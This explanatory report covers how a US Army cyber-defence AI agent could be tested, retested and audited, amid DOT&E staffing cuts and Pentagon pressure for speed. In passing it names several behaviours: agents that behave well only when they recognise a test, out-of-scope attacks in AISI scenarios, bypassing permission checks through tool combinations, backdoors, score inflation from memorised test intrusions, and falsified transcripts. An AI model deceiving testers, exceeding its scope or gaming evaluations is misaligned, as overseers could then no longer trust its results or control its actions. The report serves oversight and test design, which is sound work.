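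A separate House proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would set federal safety standards for powerful models, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). Its prospects depend on the new Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November, and incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

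### The Pentagon's operational test office

Each US military service has its own test organisation, such as the Army Test and Evaluation Command. A separate Pentagon office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), checks their work. By law, every major acquisition programme needs DOT&E's approval for its operational test plans, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025).

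In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to drop every function that the law did not require and to cut its civilian staff. He regarded the office as a drag on getting the best systems to troops, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. A year later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gave these figures for civilian positions:

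| | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole office | 89 | 30 | 45 |
| Cyber assessment programme | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The totals are sums of GAO's entries. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives a higher starting figure of 126 authorised positions.

The office also shortened the list of programmes it oversees, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some of the removed programmes had finished testing or no longer existed, and the office decided that others no longer needed its oversight. Even so, the number of programmes per civilian position rose from about 3.0 to 3.8. The remaining staff told GAO they had to take on more programmes, or programmes in fields they did not know. They warned that weapons might reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. GAO reported this as a risk and did not identify a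 weapon where it had happened.

The reorganisation also reduced the office's access to data and its influence with the services. When work stopped on a support contract, staff had trouble getting test data for about two months and lost secure workspace they needed for classified programmes. The office lost its senior deputy directors too, whose rank gave them roughly the standing of a two-star general when dealing with the services, according to Defense News. The office's independence had always depended partly on a defence secretary's willingness not to interfere.

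For cyber agents, the cuts may matter less than the limits of the oversight list. The cyber assessment programme has recovered nine of its ten positions, but it can only help with systems that reach the office. In February 2026 the list included 15 of about 110 efforts on the "middle tier" pathway, a fast track that skips some of the usual acquisition steps, according to Defense News. Coverage was this low even though DOT&E had received $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to expand it. Staff feared that the services could use the fast track to avoid operational tests required by law. Smaller purchases are even easier to miss. Project Griffin's $2.6 million pilot is far too small to count as a major programme, so DOT&E would have to choose to oversee it.

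### Three officials who did not know

In October 2026 GAO reported on a survey of ten officials, each from a different part of the Pentagon and each answering about one AI project. The projects included tools for identifying targets and processing surveillance. Three officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR report published by KJZZ. Six had identified risks in operational use, and four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI.

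The survey is too small to show how common the problem is. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects, and even if these ten were a random sample, the true share of officials who did not know could be between 7 and 65 per cent. Some of the projects were also at an early stage. Still, it's worrying that an official in charge of a project couldn't answer, because monitoring is how the owner of an agent learns that it no longer behaves as it did in the test.

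The principles come from a 2021 memo that calls for real-time monitoring but lacks the force of a department instruction. The division that promotes them had staff in only three of its ten positions in February 2026, and a council for sharing solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and address the staffing shortage. GAO asked Congress to consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations, including one to specify which organisations are responsible for which AI activities, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* (2026).

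The division now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering, who also oversees developmental testing across the department. The same official is therefore responsible for speeding up AI adoption and for the rules on testing AI during development. That could bring testers in earlier, but it makes an outside check such as DOT&E more important.

### Which changes should void a result

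After a change, the Army can identify which claims in the assurance case relied on what changed. This is more practical than voiding every result, which would mean retesting the whole agent even when it had only recorded the name of a new laptop.

When a model's weights change, every earlier claim about its judgement becomes invalid, including how many intruders the agent catches and how many healthy machines it cuts off. Supplier updates, fine-tuning and compression all change the weights. The proof about the permission check still holds, but the evidence that the agent cannot bypass the check is no longer valid.

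A new tool combined with an old one can defeat the permission check, as the inventory editor nearly did. A prompt change that looks trivial can also matter a great deal. One added sentence prevented most of Astra's out-of-scope attacks in AISI's most tempting scenarios, so an engineer who deleted a similar sentence while tidying the instructions might undo the benefit. The system's memory also changes every day without anyone deciding to change it.

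A new mission can invalidate a test result even if the agent hasn't changed. Suppose the commander extends the agent's scope to the base hospital. The agent still isolates a machine within ten seconds, as its specification requires, so its verification still holds. But some of those machines now monitor patients, so the earlier validation no longer applies.

### A retest schedule for the base's agent

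The size of a retest determines what it can detect. The agent missed 12 of 200 staged intrusions, or 6 per cent. Suppose that is its true rate and that an update doubles it to 12 per cent. If p is the miss rate, the chance of exactly k misses in n independent runs is

C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Adding up the chances for every k at or above an alarm level gives the chance of an alarm:

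| Intrusions in the retest | Alarm level | Chance of an alarm if nothing changed | Chance of an alarm if the miss rate doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7 misses | 3% | 39% |
| 200 | 19 misses | 3% | 89% |

With a quick check of 50 intrusions, testers would therefore miss a doubling more often than they caught one. For the larger check, 20 copies of the network and ten-minute runs let testers stage 200 intrusions in 100 minutes and run 3,000 server trials in about 25 hours. The outside team's attacks on the agent took the longest, at two weeks.

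A schedule for the base could look like this:

| Change | Retest | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | 200 new intrusions, 3,000 server trials, a search for backdoors, an outside attack | Two weeks |
| New tool or wider permission | Tracing of tool combinations, 3,000 server trials, an outside attack aimed at the new tool | One week |
| New instructions | 200 intrusions and the night-shift scenario | One day |
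| Memory | 200 intrusions every night, on a copy that includes the day's memory | Two hours |
| New mission or network | New scope rules and new scenarios, then the full set of tests | Several weeks |
| No known change for three months | New intrusions and an outside attack | Two weeks |

The last row is there because attackers learn even if the agent stays the same. The three-month period is a judgement, and the base should shorten it if a new attack technique appears sooner.

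The nightly check would raise a false alarm about once a month. When an alarm sounds, the base can restore the last approved memory and investigate without switching the agent off. Testers should delete the copy after each check. Otherwise the agent might remember the staged intrusions, which would raise its scores without improving its defence of the base.

If somebody finds a flaw in the agent itself, the commander may want the repair installed within hours. The base could then run just the 100-minute check at first. Until the remaining tests are complete, the agent would recommend isolations and the duty operator would carry them out.

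A rented model can change without the base knowing, so the contract should require notice of every update and time to test it before the old version is withdrawn. As a backup, testers can ask the model the same questions every day and check whether its answers change, though a small update might not change them noticeably.

### The case for speed

In a speech in January 2026, Hegseth argued that the dangers of moving too slowly on military AI "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", KJZZ reports. The department issued a memo the same month that promised an "AI-first" fighting force. In November 2025 he had said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," according to Defense News. In other words, he would accept more unreliable purchases if troops got the weapons they need sooner.

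Project Agincourt shows the same urgency. Hegseth launched it in September to create an Autonomous Warfare Command, mainly for drones and other uncrewed systems. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November set a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. None of the milestones the article reports concerns testing.

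While testing delays deployment, some intrusions that the agent would have caught get through, and their number can be estimated. Suppose the base faces 20 intrusions a month, its analysts catch 85 per cent, and the agent actually catches 94 per cent. Each month of testing then lets through 20 × (0.94 − 0.85) = 1.8 more intrusions. Delay can also make the test obsolete. In June 2025 the Pentagon expected its major programmes to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first usable capability, according to GAO's 2025 report. By then, both the agent's model and the attacks it trained on would be long out of date.

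Supporters of speed can go further and argue that use is the best test. The base's own network has real traffic, operators and intruders, so testers don't have to show that a copy resembles it. An agent that behaves well only when it recognises a test would also have much less opportunity to deceive its owners. Commercial developers already work somewhat like this. GAO's 2025 report describes leading companies that release a product with basic useful functions, then improve it using customer feedback.

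### The case for testing first

The main objection is that some harm cannot be corrected. An operator can reconnect a laptop, but if the fuel agent shuts down a hospital in a neutral country, patients may die before anyone orders it to stop. The neutral government also may not accept that the shutdown was an accident.

Operational use also produces evidence slowly. At 20 intrusions a month, the base would need 15 months to collect 300. A range with 20 copies can stage that many in two and a half hours. Putting the agent on 100 bases would cut the wait to less than five days, but all of them would then be running an untested agent with the same weaknesses. On a live network, nobody can count the intruders that both the agent and the analysts missed. Use also provides very little evidence about an attack agent that erases itself, or a project whose managers don't know whether anyone is watching.

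Tests also may not cause most of the delay. GAO's 2025 report compares testing to a canary in a coal mine. Programmes often start with unrealistic assumptions, and tests reveal the resulting faults late, when repairs are expensive. Skipping the tests would deliver the weapon sooner but leave the faults in place. GAO's 2026 annual assessment found that many fast-track programmes had begun with immature technology, according to MeriTalk. Three Democratic senators wrote in September that agencies seemed to be putting adoption ahead of governance, Military Times reports.

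### What evidence would settle it

The Pentagon could divide each programme's delays into time spent waiting for a test, running it and fixing the faults found. Cutting tests would save little time if most of the delay came from repairs. If programmes mostly waited for a test range or an approval, Hegseth would have a good case for reform, although adding testers might shorten the wait more than cutting rules.

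It could also compare the faults troops found in the 15 fast-track efforts under DOT&E's oversight with those in the other 95 or so. The office may have picked the riskiest programmes, which would bias the comparison. The Army could run a fairer experiment with an agent that isolates laptops, though nobody should try this with the fuel agent. It could randomly choose 20 bases to get the laptop agent at once and 20 to get it after a month of tests, then count missed intrusions and outages at each.

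For a single agent, the choice depends on how bad a hidden fault could be. Suppose a month of testing has a 5 per cent chance of finding a serious fault that would otherwise cause harm in use. Testing for that month means 1.8 missed intrusions, so it is worthwhile if the fault would do more harm than 1.8 ÷ 0.05 = 36 missed intrusions. A fault that cuts off a few laptops would do much less harm than that. One that cuts off every server might do more, and one that attacks a foreign hospital almost certainly would.

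Hegseth's argument is therefore stronger for the base's agent than for the fuel agent. The base could run its agent from the first day with power only to recommend, and widen the agent's authority as results came in, so the commander could use the agent while testing it. GAO's 2025 recommendations to the Pentagon also combine use with testing, by involving testers in a programme's planning and running tests in short cycles. According to GAO, all 13 recommendations were still open in March 2026, and the Army did not plan to finish revising its policies until the end of 2027.

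### Sharing results without sharing the system

Other governments and legislatures may also need to know how an agent performed. An ally may want to know whether the agent is safe to connect to a shared network. A legislature wants to know whether the armed forces followed their own rules. A rival may want assurance that another state's agents will stay out of its nuclear command systems, but it would also want to learn how to defeat those agents.

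An army can often share a test result without sharing the test method. For the base's agent, a one-page record could list the claim, the fingerprint of the tested version, the number of trials and failures, the upper bound on the failure rate, the tester's name and the result's expiry date. An ally would learn that no server lost its connection in 3,000 trials and that the true failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. The miss rate for each type of intrusion should stay secret, because an intruder would use it to choose how to attack.

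If the ally does not trust the record, it could bring its own secret set of intrusions and run them on the owner's range, using computers that both sides have inspected. The ally would see only the scores, and the owner would see neither the intrusions nor the logs. Both would have to agree beforehand on what the program may print, because a detailed score could reveal information about either side's secrets.

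For a legislature, auditors with security clearances can examine the evidence and publish a conclusion. They don't have to read all of it. The testers would first register every planned trial with the auditors, so that they couldn't run ten trials and present the best. After the tests, they would hand over a fingerprint of each of the 3,000 transcripts, and the auditors would pick 300 at random to read. The fingerprints would prevent anyone from replacing a transcript once the auditors had picked it. If 30 of the 3,000 contained a breach that the testers had left out of their report, the chance that the auditors' sample would include at least one is about

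1 − (1 − 300/3,000)^30, or 96 per cent.

This assumes that the agent has not falsified the transcripts.

Rivals are the hardest to convince of a test result. The kind of hardware that can attest to a model's training could also attest to its test score, but a rival would have even less reason than a buyer to trust the hardware's maker. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs, would remove some of the need for that trust. For a large model, however, producing the proof takes far more computing than running the model, and it is harder still when an agent uses live tools. Both methods cover only one model in one test, so neither could show a rival that the tested agent is the one in service or that its owner has no other.
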